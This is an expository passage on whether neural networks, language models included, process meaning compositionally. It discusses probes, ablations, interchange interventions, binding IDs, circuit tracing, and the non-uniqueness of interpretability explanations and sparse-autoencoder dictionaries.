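A fitted tensor product also has its own word vectors, so it doesn't show whether a phrase's vector can be built from the model's vectors for the words. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) examines this for compound words by comparing six ways of calculating a compound's vector from the vectors of its parts. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) work out a vector for each attribute, add the vectors to predict a held-out combination, and compare the prediction with the model's actual vector. A close match isn't always desirable, however. The meaning of "hot dog" isn't the sum of the meanings of "hot" and "dog", so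 if a model understands the phrase, its vector should differ from the predicted one.

### Information that nothing uses

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose the "not good" network had a third hidden unit, E = ReLU(not), whose outgoing weight was zero. A probe could detect "not" from E without error, but removing E would not change the network's outputs. As Sawant and Krejčí point out, finding information with a probe doesn't explain how the network uses it. The same is true of describing a neuron or finding an item in an autoencoder's dictionary.

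Failing to find information can be more conclusive, but only if the investigator has considered the whole layer. In the original "not good" network, both hidden units are 0 whether the input is "not" alone or contains neither word. Because the hidden layer is identical in both cases, neither a probe on that layer nor the later calculation can distinguish them. In a transformer, information missing from one token's vector might still reach later layers through the vectors of other tokens.

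The experiments on full stops have the same limitation as probes. They used a newly trained decoder to recover the sentence from the full stop's vector, but the language models themselves might never use the vector that way. To get closer to the models' own processing, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. In every layer, they replaced its vectors for the varying parts of the input with tensor products, and had the model answer from those. This goes beyond observation because it changes the input to later computation.

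The best tensor products represented each token's vector as a combination of that token and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". With these, average accuracy never fell more than 2.4 percentage points below the unmodified model's. Tensor products with only one word and role per token did worse, which suggests that the model's vectors combine information from several words. The best imitations preserved what GPT-OSS needed for the tasks, but they may also have included parts it didn't need. For example, a tensor product that records positions from both ends of a list can perfectly imitate a network that records them from only one end. To find out which parts matter, researchers have to change each one separately and see whether the answers change as predicted.

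## Changing the inside to see whether the parts are used

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. If a network operates on a meaningful part, changing that part should predictably change every output that depends on it and leave the others unchanged. Evans predicted this pattern of losses for a speaker who forgets a word. Intervention tests process compositionality more directly than probes or heatmaps do, because it acts on the steps between input and output.

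It can separate networks that behave identically, such as the two small "not good" networks described earlier. One computes A − B, where unit A is active for "good" without "not", and unit B only when both words are present. The other computes C − 2D, where C is active whenever "good" is present, and D only when both words are. An experimenter who sets one unit at a time to zero gets these outputs:

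| Unit removed | Output for "good" | Output for "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| None, in either network | 1 | −1 |
| A | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

Removing C lowers both outputs by 1, so "good" makes the same contribution to both phrases in that network. Removing D makes "not good" as positive as "good", as we would expect if D carries the negation. In the other network, removing A affects only "good" on its own, and no unit contributes "good" to both phrases.

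However, no input to the intact network could produce the output of −2, because D is active only when "good" is present, and then C is active too. Removing C puts the network in a state that never normally occurs. The arithmetic is still easy to interpret in a network this small, but in a large one, an abnormal state might cause effects that have nothing to do with normal processing.

### A subnetwork for each half of a rule

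Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used ablation to find out whether networks divide a task into parts. In one task, a network sees four pictures and has to pick the odd one out. Three of them follow a rule, such as that one shape is inside another and touches it. A network could solve this with one detector for "inside" and another for "contact", which Lepori and colleagues call subroutines. It could also compare each picture with a stored template of the whole pattern. Both methods give the right answers, so the researchers looked for the detectors as follows:

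1. They trained a network on the whole rule, then froze its weights.
2. They searched for a subnetwork that could detect "inside" while ignoring "contact".
3. They tested this subnetwork on puzzles that depended on "inside" and on puzzles that depended on "contact". It should do better on the "inside" puzzles.
4. They removed the subnetwork from the original network and ran the same tests on what was left. This time, the "inside" puzzles should suffer more.

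They then did the same for "contact". The search used a mask m, which multiplies each weight by 1 to keep it or by 0 to drop it, and minimised

(error on the subroutine) + λ × (number of weights kept)

Millions of weights allow too many possible masks to try them all, so the search began with mask values between 0 and 1 and gradually pushed each one to 0 or 1.

Two other rules for pictures combined the number of shapes with either "inside" or "contact". The language tasks used sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject, or a pronoun like "himself" with the noun it referred to. The subroutines were detecting whether each of the two words was singular or plural. Lepori and colleagues trained three networks of each type for each task. They excluded the vision transformer because it never reached 90% accuracy on any picture task.

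In the remaining architectures, the subnetworks were consistently better at their own subroutine than at the other one. The results of removing them were more mixed. The table counts the cases in which removal had a statistically significant selective effect:

| Network | Cases | Subroutines affected selectively |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional, pictures) | 3 of 6 | "Inside" and "number" when paired with each other; "contact" when paired with "number" |
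| Wide ResNet50 (convolutional, pictures) | 2 of 6 | "Contact" when paired with "inside" or with "number" |
| BERT-Small (transformer, sentences) | 3 of 4 | Subject, pronoun, and the noun the pronoun refers to |

Lepori and colleagues repeated the search on untrained networks with random weights. They could still find subnetworks that performed a chosen subroutine, so finding one is weak evidence of what a network has learned. But removing these subnetworks didn't have the predicted effect. In ResNet50 it reduced accuracy to chance on everything, and in BERT-Small it often damaged the wrong subroutine. The selective failures in trained networks are therefore the important evidence.

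This comparison somewhat favoured the trained networks. For each one, the researchers picked the search settings that maximised the selective effect of removal, then used the same settings on the random networks without tuning any for them. They measured the final results on separate test examples, which guards against settings that worked well only by chance but doesn't remove the trained networks' advantage.

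BERT-Small more reliably had its subroutines in removable subnetworks when it started from weights pretrained on general text than when it started from random weights. In one pretrained network, about 8,500 of 12.8 million weights were enough to tell singular subjects from plural ones. Pretraining on images brought no clear benefit.

The study is good evidence that some networks divide a rule into separately removable parts without being designed to. It doesn't show that the parts are the ones a grammarian would name. The subject was always the second word of the sentence, so a subnetwork could succeed by checking that word, without identifying the subject. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they asked only how the network organises its subroutines. They also had to specify the subroutines in advance.

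### When other parts make up for a loss

Removing a part may have little effect because the rest of the network compensates. Suppose units P and Q each have an activation of 1 when the subject of a sentence is singular, and the output is the smaller of P + Q and 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. An experimenter who removes one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

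Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, give two scores that bring out the problem:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part / normal performance)
sufficiency = performance with only the part working normally / normal performance

In the example, P and Q each have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, and the pair has a necessity of 1. Barez and colleagues report that many behaviours of real models depend on several redundant pathways. Researchers rarely find a small set of components that is both necessary and sufficient, and the sets they do find typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

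Redundancy may explain some of the mixed results in *Break It Down*. In two of the three ResNet50 networks trained on "number" and "contact", the subnetworks for "number" had fewer than 700,000 weights, while those for "contact" had 6 to 8 million. Removing the "number" subnetworks had no clear selective effect, perhaps because the networks could still count shapes in other ways using the many remaining weights. Lepori and colleagues had tried to limit such compensation by training without dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training and makes networks more resistant to ablation. Networks trained with dropout might have shown weaker effects.

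Compensation weakens negative results more than positive ones. It can hide a part that the network uses, but it can't easily explain why removing certain weights damages one subroutine and spares another. A bigger risk with positive results is that the removal itself causes the damage by leaving the network in an abnormal state. Barez and colleagues recommend removing random components of the same size for comparison. Researchers can also replace activations with their average or with activations from another input, instead of setting them to zero.

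### Swapping a sum between two additions

Taking activations from another input also allows a more precise test, because the experimenter can predict what the new output should be. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a method around such swaps, which they call interchange interventions. The experimenter first writes down a symbolic model of how the network might work, including its intermediate steps, and guesses where in the network each step's result is. The experimenter then runs the network on one input, replaces the activations at one of these locations with those from a second input, and lets the network finish. If the symbolic model is right, the same swap in it should give the same answer. When this holds for every possible swap, the symbolic model is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that preserves its causes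 and effects.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, holds the result at a location L, and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. Geiger and colleagues' example replaces the activations at L with those from the input (4, 5, 6), for which x + y is 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

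A correct answer to this one swap wouldn't confirm the hypothesis. If L actually held y + z, the swap would bring in 5 + 6 = 11, and the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. More swaps into (1, 2, 3) can distinguish the possibilities:

| Source of the swapped activations | Output if L holds x + y | Output if L holds y + z | Output if the network doesn't use L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 6 |
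| (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| (2, 1, 6) | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network's output matches the symbolic model's) / (all swaps tested)

On these three swaps, a network that holds x + y at L is 100% accurate. A network that holds y + z there, or that doesn't use L, gets one of the three right. A network that doesn't use L still passes the last swap because 2 + 1 equals 1 + 2, so the symbolic model predicts no change. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid special attention to swaps that should change the answer.

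They applied the method to networks that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences contained many words like "every", "no" and "not". The correct answers came from a symbolic model that works out the relation between matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. BERT got 88.5% of new examples right, against 46.3% for a recurrent network.

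For each kind of phrase, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples and tried a million swaps at each candidate location. They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap between two members matched the symbolic model, in both directions. BERT's groups were sizeable for nearly every kind of phrase, and the recurrent network's were much smaller. The relation between the object phrases of the two sentences, for example, best matched BERT's fourth-layer vector for an adjective in one of those phrases. Probes detected information about this relation at almost every location examined, but swaps at only a few of them affected the answer in the predicted way.

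This is evidence that BERT computed a relation between phrases and used it to reach the answer, which is much closer to process compositionality than anything a probe can show. But the evidence covers only some of the examples. The researchers also tested each kind of phrase separately, so the results don't establish that BERT carried out all the steps of the symbolic model in a single computation.

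Swapping whole units fails when a part is spread across several of them. The two units introduced earlier compute u = x + y and v = x − y. For x = 3 and y = 4, they are 7 and −1, and for x = 10 and y = 2, they are 12 and 8. An experimenter can't change x to 10 and keep y at 4 by swapping one unit. Copying only u from the second case into the first gives 12 and −1, which corresponds to x = 5.5 and y = 6.5. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines distributed interchange interventions, which handle such cases. The experimenter swaps the combination (u + v)/2, which equals x, and leaves (u − v)/2, which equals y, unchanged. This gives the correct values, 14 and 6. However, the experimenter has to search for the right combination, and a search that is too flexible makes matches too easy to find.

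Swaps can also be used to train networks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network so that, after a swap, it gives the output that a symbolic model predicts. The idea is that having a certain causal structure just means responding to interventions in certain ways. To the extent that the training succeeds, the researchers know which parts the network operates on, because they chose them.

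### Who lives in which country

If a text says that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, a model reading it has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Representing the two people and the two countries isn't enough, because they could also be paired the other way, with Alice in Bangkok. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how models do this, mainly in a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters.

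Their hypothesis was that the model adds a matching label, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors for a person and their country:

vector for the k-th person = (the person) + (person label k)
vector for the k-th country = (the country) + (country label k)

To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country whose label matches his. This labeling differs from a tensor product, which multiplies a word's vector by a role's vector instead of adding them.

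Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the activations for one country with those for a country in the same position in another text. The model's answer changed for the person paired with that country, but not for the other person. They then altered the information about word positions as if the two countries had changed places. This had little effect, so the model wasn't simply matching the first person with the first country in the text.

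The most direct test was to exchange the labels. The researchers estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over 500 samples. They then added this difference to the vector for the first country and subtracted it from the vector for the second. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often its answers still matched the original text:

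| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' labels exchanged | 0% | 3% |
| People's labels exchanged | 0% | 1% |
| Both exchanged | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size to both | 97% | 100% |

The last two rows give some evidence against the objection that interventions create abnormal states. Exchanging the labels a second time restored the right answers, as the hypothesis predicts, whereas it should have made things worse if the first exchange had merely disrupted the model. The random changes had almost no effect, so the results depended on the direction of the change and not just on its size. However, the overall state may still have been one that no text produces, because Feng and Steinhardt kept the vectors for later words fixed, although those vectors would normally respond to earlier ones.

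The labels also work across tasks. For texts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the labels with ones from other tasks. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Labels from texts that listed all the people before all the countries gave 87%, compared with 88% for labels from the original task. Labels from questions about coloured shapes gave 71%, and those from short biographies 47%. The model therefore seems to have a fairly general way of marking things that belong together, much as the formulas in COGS use x₁ to show that the cat is what smiled.

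A label of this kind means nothing by itself, but it helps determine how the model interprets the whole text, which is enough to make it a meaningful part on Nefdt's definition. The experiments don't show how the model assigns or compares the labels, though Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads do the comparing. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied the circuits involved in such tasks at about the same time.

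Exchanging labels had a more reliable effect in larger models, in both families that Feng and Steinhardt tested. This counts against the assumption that larger models must be harder to interpret. But models don't always use binding labels. On one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism that combined the two items directly.

### Tracing circuits in large models

A circuit is a group of connected components that together produce some behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known circuit that continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, for example, a model should predict C. In a small transformer, one attention head adds information about each token to the vector for the next, so the vector for C records that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the next layer uses this record to find C and make it the likely prediction. The circuit works whatever the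 tokens are, so it acts as a general rule, not a list of memorised sequences. Ablation experiments confirm that models with only attention layers rely on such heads. Larger models have more complicated versions.

Finding circuits like this by hand takes a long time. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a more automatic method in *Circuit Tracing* and tested it on an 18-layer language model. Most of a transformer's units outside the attention heads respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits hard to trace, so the method replaces these units with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder uses a large dictionary of items, but it is designed to reproduce what the original units would have computed, and each item can contribute to several later layers.

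For a given prompt, the method then calculates how strongly each active item affects each later one:

direct influence = (activation of the earlier item) × (strength of the paths to the later item)

The result is a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to the model's answer. It often has too many connections to read, so researchers remove the weak ones and group similar items. Because the replacement only imitates the original model, they also need to test their findings by intervening in the original.

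One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, items for Dallas activated items for Texas, which combined with items for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas items and activated ones for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This interchange intervention on an intermediate step is strong evidence that, on this prompt, the model identified the state and then used it to find the capital.

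The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. A model can therefore compose an answer and recall it by association at the same time, so asking whether it composes or memorises can be a false choice even for a single answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats such parallel mechanisms as a reason to think that models' understanding is very different from ours.

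Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a cruder intervention, in which researchers amplified a model's item for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions, including one about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. This shows that the item can affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of what the item does at its normal strength, because ordinary text may never produce a state like the amplified one.

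Circuit tracing leaves much unexplained. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from these successes. Barez and colleagues consider selective reporting a problem throughout the field.

Even a successful graph has gaps. If the original units would have produced an output of 1 and the transcoder produces 0.8, the remaining 0.2 has no explanation. The graphs from PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, a public software package based on Anthropic's method, include these remainders as "error nodes". Investigators can see how much an error node contributes to the answer, but not what it represents. Barez and colleagues give a general measure of what is missing when a method rebuilds activations:

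unexplained share = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the real activation vector, ĥ is its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average of the real vectors. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always equals h̄ scores 1. A low score doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because the small missing part might matter for the answer.

The original graphs also treated attention as fixed. Like some early versions of relevance propagation for transformers, they could show information moving from one word to another, but not why the model connected those two words. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention through interactions between features at different positions, and add these explanations to the graphs.

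### Mechanisms as an answer to opacity

Rabiza (2024) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that this kind of research can at least partly open the black box. Rabiza draws on philosophers of biology and neuroscience who hold that scientists often explain a phenomenon by showing how the parts of a system produce it. Scientists do this by dividing the system into parts and operations (decomposition), matching the operations to the parts (localisation), and putting the results together in a working model (recomposition).

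All three appear in a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families and traced the connections between them. They concluded that detectors for simple patterns feed detectors for lines, which feed detectors for curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this plan, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals. This is a demanding check, because a missing step would probably have made the copy fail. But similar responses alone wouldn't prove that the two networks work the same way, so the traced connections are still essential evidence.

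Rabiza connects this to Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to someone who doesn't know its epistemically relevant elements. In a neural network, these elements need not be individual neurons. Creel had doubted that a map of a network's components would help, because the neurons are so small and numerous. Rabiza replies that circuits and patterns of activation are larger units, which researchers can identify and understand.

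This reply is sound but limited, since Rabiza concedes that it mainly concerns structural transparency, or knowledge of how the components carry out the computation. Someone can describe every component without knowing the whole algorithm, and Creel considers knowledge of the algorithm the main thing missing for neural networks. Interchange interventions do better because the symbolic model specifies an algorithm, which the swaps then test. So far, however, they have confirmed only fragments of algorithms for language, such as a relation between two phrases or a match between two labels.

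Rabiza also accepts that scale is a limit. The curve study explained a family of ten neurons in the fifth layer of a 22-layer network, and an early study of dictionary items used a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. GPT-3 already had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters in 2020. Researchers have since traced circuits in much larger models, but only for one prompt at a time.

These limits matter less for Nefdt's argument than for a complete explanation of a network. Nefdt's premise is that opacity prevents investigators from identifying the parts a network operates on. A few well-tested exceptions are enough to refute this as a general claim, and the binding labels are a strong candidate for such an exception. The labels don't show that models usually process sentences this way.

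Rabiza also warns that large networks may resemble what philosophers call non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others. If that were true throughout a network, removing any part would tend to disrupt everything, and changing a single label would not cleanly swap two answers. The experiments by Lepori and colleagues and by Feng and Steinhardt suggest that some networks are more decomposable than this, at least on simple tasks.

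## Whether the evidence picks out one decomposition

Several decompositions of the same network can pass every test in an experiment. The evidence identifies one of them only if it rules out all the others. Otherwise, an investigator who has found meaningful parts can't be sure that the network uses those parts and not others.

### Two readings of one matrix

In Smolensky's scheme, the matrix for "dog bites man" had the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). It came from these vectors:

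dog = (1, 0), man = (0, 1), agent = (0.6, 0.8), patient = (0.8, −0.6)

A rival set exchanges the numbers for words with the numbers for roles:

dog = (0.6, 0.8), man = (0.8, −0.6), agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1)

Binding each word to its role and adding the results gives exactly the same matrix, so this sentence alone isn't enough to decide between the two sets. The matrix for "Man bites dog" does distinguish them, because its rows are (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), whereas the rival vectors would give (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

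Other rival decompositions fit both sentences. One swaps the original vectors for "dog" and "man" and also swaps the vectors for agent and patient. A third sentence, "dog bites cat", rules it out, as long as "cat" and "man" have different vectors. After that, only the scale is undetermined, because doubling every word vector and halving every role vector leaves all three matrices unchanged.

More contexts therefore narrow the choice, but only among the kinds of decomposition the investigator considers. All these candidates were tensor products with two roles, but a dictionary with a separate item for each word in each role, such as "dog as agent", would also fit the three sentences perfectly.

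### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

To find out how many explanations can survive the usual tests, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One of them had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It had learned the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Many formulas compute XOR, including these:

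(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

The upper formula combines two general facts about the inputs, that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1. The lower one is close to a list of the two cases in which the answer is 1. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas up to a fixed depth.

In one search, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in a network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates. A single unit can allow more than one reading. For example, a unit whose activation is x + y can be read as OR if values of 1 or more count as "true", or as AND if only 2 does. The researchers accepted a reading only if it was consistent with the steps before and after it. Even so, the circuits had an average of 536 acceptable readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

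Another search started from two candidate formulas and looked for groups of units that matched their intermediate steps. A match had to pass the interchange intervention test perfectly, meaning that swapping activations always changed the output as the formula predicted. The search found 159 matches, including some for each formula. The test therefore did not establish which formula the network used or where it carried out the steps.

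The counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different. But that doesn't explain why two different formulas both passed.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. The number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, up to about four functions. Adding sentences in the matrix example had a similar effect, since units that serve several purposes allow fewer readings.

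Language models perform many different tasks with the same weights, which might reduce the number of rival explanations, but they are also much larger, which might increase it. Méloux and colleagues also tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. Those layers had only three units each, so the result is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights.

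### A proof that any algorithm can fit

When a part is spread over several units, an investigator has to translate the activations into the steps of an algorithm before swapping anything. The translation can perform the computation that the investigator attributes to the network. Suppose one layer only copies three inputs, x, y and z, and the next layer adds all three at once. To test whether the network computes x + y first, an investigator rewrites x and y as their sum and difference, swaps the sum, and translates back.

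For the input (1, 2, 3), the sum x + y is 3 and the difference x − y is −1. If the investigator replaces the sum with 9, its value for the input (4, 5, 6), and keeps the difference at −1, then x becomes 4 and y becomes 5. The output is then 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as it would be if the network had computed x + y first. Every other swap would succeed too. If the investigator rewrote y and z in the same way, the network would seem to have computed y + z first, even though the layer has not added any of the inputs together.

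Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. They allow the translation to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Under the following conditions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, and every swap between inputs succeeds:

- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as it is with sentences.
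- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the correct outputs.

Roughly, because the translation contains complete information about the inputs, it can map them to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, in which a model fits its examples without capturing a general pattern.

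The theorem guarantees only that such a translation exists, so they also tested whether one could be learned in practice. They used models with 31 to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. In each text, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model should name the recipient. If the text is about Kristi and Juana, for example, and Kristi gives a mango to someone, the model should name Juana. The algorithm has a single intermediate step, which checks whether the text named the giver first or second.

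When the translation was a small neural network, swaps succeeded 100% of the time, even in language models with random weights that couldn't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gets the answers right.

### Linear translations and new names

One reply is to allow only linear translations, on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. In the largest Pythia model, the success of linear translations roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as it should in a good test. But Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify preferring linear translations, and they cite evidence that networks represent some concepts in other ways.

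The choice of translation also affects where an investigator locates a step of the computation. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear translations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but more flexible translations worked almost perfectly in every layer.

Another reply is to require that the learned translation also work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it hadn't been trained on, it mostly failed. It had apparently learned about particular names rather than the roles of giver and recipient. A test with new sentences but familiar names would not have revealed this.

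However, the sum-and-difference translation meets both requirements, because it is linear and works for all numbers. As a control, an investigator can apply the same translation directly to the inputs, before the network has computed anything. It succeeds there too, so its success in a later layer is not evidence of a computation.

The interventions on language models described earlier are less vulnerable to this problem. Geiger and colleagues swapped whole vectors in BERT without translating them, and Feng and Steinhardt exchanged binding labels by adding and subtracting one fixed difference. Operations this simple are unlikely to solve the task themselves.

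### Dictionaries that change from run to run

A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary items, so researchers can train one repeatedly and check whether it learns the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Each item has one vector for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activations. Paulo and Belrose matched these vectors between the two autoencoders by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted an item as shared if both its vectors matched the same item in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

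Two autoencoders for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42% of their 32,768 items. Two for Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 items each, shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared items were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Autoencoders with the sparsity penalty described earlier also overlapped more than the newer type used in the main experiments, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest items.

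Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the unstable items matter less than one would expect from their number. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that an item had a close match in another run about 75% of the time on average, though this study used a different model, a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule. Most items reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

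The researchers then removed stable and unstable items and measured the effect on GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable items had much less effect, even though the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they were active. Unstable items also tended to respond to superficial features of the text. Their descriptions mentioned fragments of words 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable items.

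Although the unstable items changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the space of activations. In the same way, two surveyors could describe positions in the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. An investigator who treats the unstable items as the network's parts may therefore be mistaking an arbitrary choice of axes for a discovery.

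An autoencoder can also rebuild activations well without finding reproducible items. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its items strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that such dictionaries eventually converge as the data grow, but they assume that all the best dictionaries contain the same items, so the proof can't be used to show that a unique dictionary exists.

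### Items that split and combine

The size of the dictionary affects what its items represent. As the "dog bites man" example showed, the penalty for using many items favours items that represent whole combinations, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a small dictionary with separate items for "blue" and "square" and a larger one with a single item for "blue square".

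Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 autoencoders whose dictionaries held between 768 and 98,304 items by moving items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some items reduced the smaller autoencoder's error, so they carried information it lacked. Others increased the error because they duplicated items already there. Several of these resembled more than one item in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger autoencoder had combined those smaller-dictionary items.

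Leask and colleagues also trained another autoencoder on the dictionary's directions. It broke an item for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. A grammarian would treat "Einstein" as a single part of a sentence, whereas a model might need only "scientist" to answer a question about his profession. Training an autoencoder doesn't show which division the network uses. The researchers recommend choosing the dictionary's size to suit the task.

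Readable items may not reflect anything a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, an automatic test of how well descriptions fitted the items gave similar scores for random and trained models. A likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different vectors, so an autoencoder can recover structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random network.

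### The shortest faithful description

Investigators could also choose between rivals by preferring the simplest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to dismiss a completely different account. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make the preference more precise. They begin by defining a compositional model, which consists of:

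- a diagram of boxes and wires, which shows the components and how information flows between them
- a syntax, which specifies the available boxes and wires and how they can fit together
- a semantics, which contains the functions, matrices or other operations that boxes can stand for
- an assignment, written [ · ], that gives each box its operation and preserves the structure of the diagram.

Preserving the structure means that connecting two boxes corresponds to carrying out one operation after the other. If box f feeds into box g, then:

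[f followed by g] = [f] followed by [g]

This definition applies the principle of compositionality to the components of a network instead of words, with the "meaning" of a component being what it computes. As Gauderis and colleagues accept, anyone can describe any network this way, for example by drawing each layer as a box. A network that had memorised whole sentences would also qualify, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a network composes the meanings of words.

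The framework therefore depends on its criteria for choosing between diagrams. An explanation of a component has to agree with what the component computes, so an investigator can't label a box "negation" just because of its position. The explanation must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the computation within a set tolerance, which excludes descriptions like "a mathematical function". Among the explanations that pass, the best is the one with the lowest total:

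length of the diagram + length of the components' operations + cost of relating the operations to human concepts

A new diagram is an improvement if it saves at least as much on the first two terms as it adds to the third. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. They illustrate the first two terms with a classifier that has 64 input features and four outputs, for two animals and two colours. Each box or wire costs 16 bits and each weight 8 bits:

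| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour paths with a shared component | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The diagram with separate paths gives the shortest description, which matches how a person would describe the task. However, this result depends on how many bits each box or wire takes. If each took 80 bits, the single block would need 2,288 bits and the separate paths 2,320, so the description without parts would be the shortest.

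The effort of relating operations to human concepts is harder to measure because it varies from person to person. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people usually find easy to understand. This may make the best explanation more readable, but the network may not work in a readable way.

A short description can also misrepresent the process, as Søgaard's small approximations can. In practice, Gauderis and colleagues allow a new diagram to match only the original's overall behaviour, so a short rule could replace a memorised list. Requiring the new diagram to preserve what each original component computes would reduce this risk, but would make it harder to find parts that are spread across several components. Their paper doesn't test the framework on a trained language model.

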